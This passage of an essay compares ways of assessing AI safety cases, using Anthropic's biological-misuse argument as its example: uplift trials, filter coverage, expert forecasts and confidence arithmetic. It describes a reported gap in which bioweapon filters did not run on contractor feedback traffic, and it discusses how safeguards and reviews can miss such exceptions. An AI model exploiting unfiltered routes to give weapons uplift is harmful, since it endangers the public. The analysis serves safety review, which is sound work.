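The argument for the middle step is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a written virology test on which human experts score 22%, so it knows enough to advise a novice, and a novice with its advice can therefore do the work. The laboratory trial undercuts the last inference, because access to knowledgeable models didn't clearly lead to more success. It doesn't rebut the conclusion, because a small trial that finds no clear difference is weak evidence that there is none. The age of the models in the trial also partly undercuts this objection.

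A reviewer can also question the generalisation that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely on it too much, and cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The trial gives them some support. 55% of people succeeded at growing cells without AI, far more than the researchers expected, though this task supposedly depends on hands-on experience.

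The step about safeguards relies on another generalisation, that filters check what users ask and what the model answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large exception. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors who vetted them could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker. This doesn't show that anyone misused the access. A reviewer who asked "are there exceptions?" about every step might have found this one earlier.

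Outside reviewers already use undercutting arguments. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research and concluded, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its verdict, partly because a staff survey was too small and too badly framed to provide much evidence about overall risk. METR could make this argument without showing that the risk was high. Such reviews depend on someone asking for them, and Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request one for the August report had not done so.

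This method helps a reviewer spot the inferential gap between a test score and a real attack. It doesn't help the reviewer judge how much a trial of mid-2025 models should still count at the end of 2026, because in the hybrid theory the trial either defeats the argument or doesn't.

### As a scenario network

In a criminal case, the evidence is usually an effect of the crime, as when Adam takes the cup and leaves a fingerprint. An attack that hasn't happened leaves no traces, and the result of a laboratory trial isn't an effect of the attack. An analyst who copied the structure of the Anjum network would therefore have no evidence to attach to most of the events.

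Unlike the crime networks, this network needs a variable for how much AI helps novices, with arrows to the trial result and to the event "the attacker succeeds in the laboratory". The trial result changes the probabilities of different amounts of help, which in turn change the probability of the event. For a current model, the analyst also has to include how much more it helps than the models of mid-2025. If that difference is very uncertain, even a perfect trial of the old models would hardly affect the answer, so repeating the trial with new models would be more useful than enlarging the old one.

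Nobody has published good figures for most of the other inputs, including how often novices try, how often they get past the safeguards, and how often someone who can do separate tasks could complete a whole project. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some people do try to misuse its models this way. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so we can't calculate a rate from them. The scenario idiom would also require the probability of each step if the story is false, and "false" covers everything from no attempt at all to an attack by an expert.

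Even without those numbers, drawing the graph can show that steps assumed to be independent are not. A patient and capable attacker is more likely both to find an unfiltered route to the model and to succeed in the laboratory. Multiplying the average probabilities would therefore underestimate the overall probability, as in the earlier two-step example.

### As a ranked case model

Suppose a novice tries to carry out such an attack with help from a model that Anthropic places at CB-1. The company's published position suggests an order roughly like this:

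| Rank | Case |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model could really help, but the filters stop it |
| 2 | The model gives real help, but the attack fails for another reason |
| 3 | The model gives little real help, and the attack fails |
| 4 | The model gives real help, and the attack succeeds |

"The attack fails" is presumptively valid because it holds in the top-ranked case, but it isn't conclusive because the last case remains on the list. Keeping that case on the list is one way to read "very low but not negligible". The first case doesn't apply to the contractors' traffic, which is unfiltered. The conclusion still holds there, but it depends on attacks failing for other reasons. A reviewer can therefore see which safeguard the argument depends on, and can catch a developer who treats a presumption as proof.

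As with the smoke from the house, the ranking doesn't show how probable the lower cases are, and with catastrophic risks the lowest one matters most. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it decided that the model was below CB-2, a threshold concerning new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A ranking would put "below CB-2" first for both Mythos 5 and the earlier models, so it wouldn't show that Anthropic had become less confident.

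The list of cases is also more open-ended than a list of suspects usually is. Attackers could combine several models, recruit someone with more training or use tools that don't exist yet. In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic states the corresponding assumption as a claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is good practice, because a reviewer can challenge a stated claim more easily than a case missing from the list.

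### As a table of hypotheses

A table in the style of analysis of competing hypotheses can compare different answers to the question of how much AI helps. Nine people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, and four of them had AI. Taking the total of nine as given, it is possible to calculate how probable that split would be under each hypothesis:

| Evidence | AI makes no difference | AI doubles the odds of success | AI triples the odds |
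|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the nine had AI | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| Models beat experts on written tests | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| People with AI wrote better plans | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The first row favours "no difference" over "doubles the odds" by about 2.4 to 1. That is weaker evidence than the neighbour's statement in the missing cup case, which had a likelihood ratio of 3. An analyst who marked the trial "inconsistent" with the hypothesis that AI helps would give it far too much weight. Adding the pooled estimate as a separate row would also be a mistake, because it comes largely from the same people.

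The table also shows which evidence looks impressive but doesn't favor one column over another. A model could do very well on written tests whether or not novices can use its answers. Of the five kinds of evidence in Anthropic's February table on known weapons, three are automated tests of the model, and only one compares people with and without its help. If the reviewer adds a column for "the newest models triple the odds", she has no laboratory trial to enter under it.

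The table can't turn an answer about laboratory tasks into a risk of catastrophe. Someone certain that AI triples the odds would still need all the inputs the network lacked.

### Numbers throughout, words alone, or a mixture?

Numbers can show that a test was too imprecise for the decision it was meant to inform. Anthropic had said that its stronger safeguards would be necessary if AI multiplied the score for written plans by 2.8. Claude Opus 4 multiplied it by 2.53, but Anthropic reports the score with AI as 63% give or take 13 points, against 25% without, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 2 to 3. The test couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold, and Anthropic sensibly applied the safeguards anyway. Outsiders couldn't have noticed how imprecise the test was if Anthropic had reported only "moderate uplift".

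The case is weaker for putting a number on every step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent and equally certain, each needs a confidence p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 0.993

for the whole part to reach 95%. Another method adds up the doubts instead, which gives a minimum level of confidence even if the components depend on each other. It requires practically the same figure, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues think developers would struggle to be 99.3% sure of claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more components.

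Barrett and colleagues also explain why the total could mislead. One claim is that the company will detect new kinds of attack within a day, and another is that it will take the system offline quickly. Both may depend on the same staff and budget, so they aren't independent. Every additional claim also lowers the total, which makes a thorough argument look worse than a careless one. They suggest looking for separate lines of evidence that support the same claim by different means, because these can raise confidence in it. They also mention Bayesian networks as an alternative to simply multiplying the probabilities.

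Another objection is that the experts who would supply the missing inputs may be wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without AI and 5.2% with it. One trial with so few successes doesn't discredit expert estimates in general, but these forecasters were answering a much narrower question than anyone estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

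Words alone avoid false precision, but two readers can take "very low" to mean risks a thousand times apart. They also make it easy to confuse a small risk with a weak argument for a small risk. Take an invented system whose developer puts the probability of disaster at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability would then be one in a thousand, the overall probability is

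0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A drop in confidence can therefore matter more than a new test result. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes such a drop from the August report, in which Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

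In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the debate about how to verify safety claims starts in the wrong place. She considers companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather companies and outside investigators published far more of the underlying evidence. She wants investigators to form and test their own hypotheses instead of checking a structured safety case line by line. Her argument counts equally against relying on a verbal verdict and relying on a precise total based on unpublished judgements.

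For the biological example, a mixture seems the most defensible choice. A story with arguments covers every step, including those nobody has measured. Numbers belong where someone has collected data, with a range and a threshold that the developer fixes in advance, and a small network can connect each result to the step it bears on. The remaining steps stay in words and are marked as gaps. However, the best-measured steps may not be the ones people disagree about most, and a few exact figures about laboratory tasks could make the whole argument look more solid than it is. The mixture also gives a decision-maker no total to compare with a limit, and anyone who must compare this risk with others will still want at least a rough overall range.

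Barrett and colleagues give qualified support to using numbers. They expect estimating confidence to improve a safety case even if the final figure isn't credible, partly because it helps developers decide which objections to investigate first. But John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who developed the method Barrett and colleagues used, recommend it mainly for less critical systems, and systems that pose catastrophic risks are highly critical.

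No study appears to have compared scenario networks, case models, hypothesis tables and stories combined with arguments on the same AI safety argument. Barrett and colleagues compared only two ways of combining probabilities, on one part of one argument. A comparison would also be harder than with crimes. A conclusion about a past murder can't change who did it, but a developer who concludes that a model is dangerous adds safeguards. If no attack follows, the conclusion may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. The model also changes over time. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz thought even that gap of about a month was now a long time.
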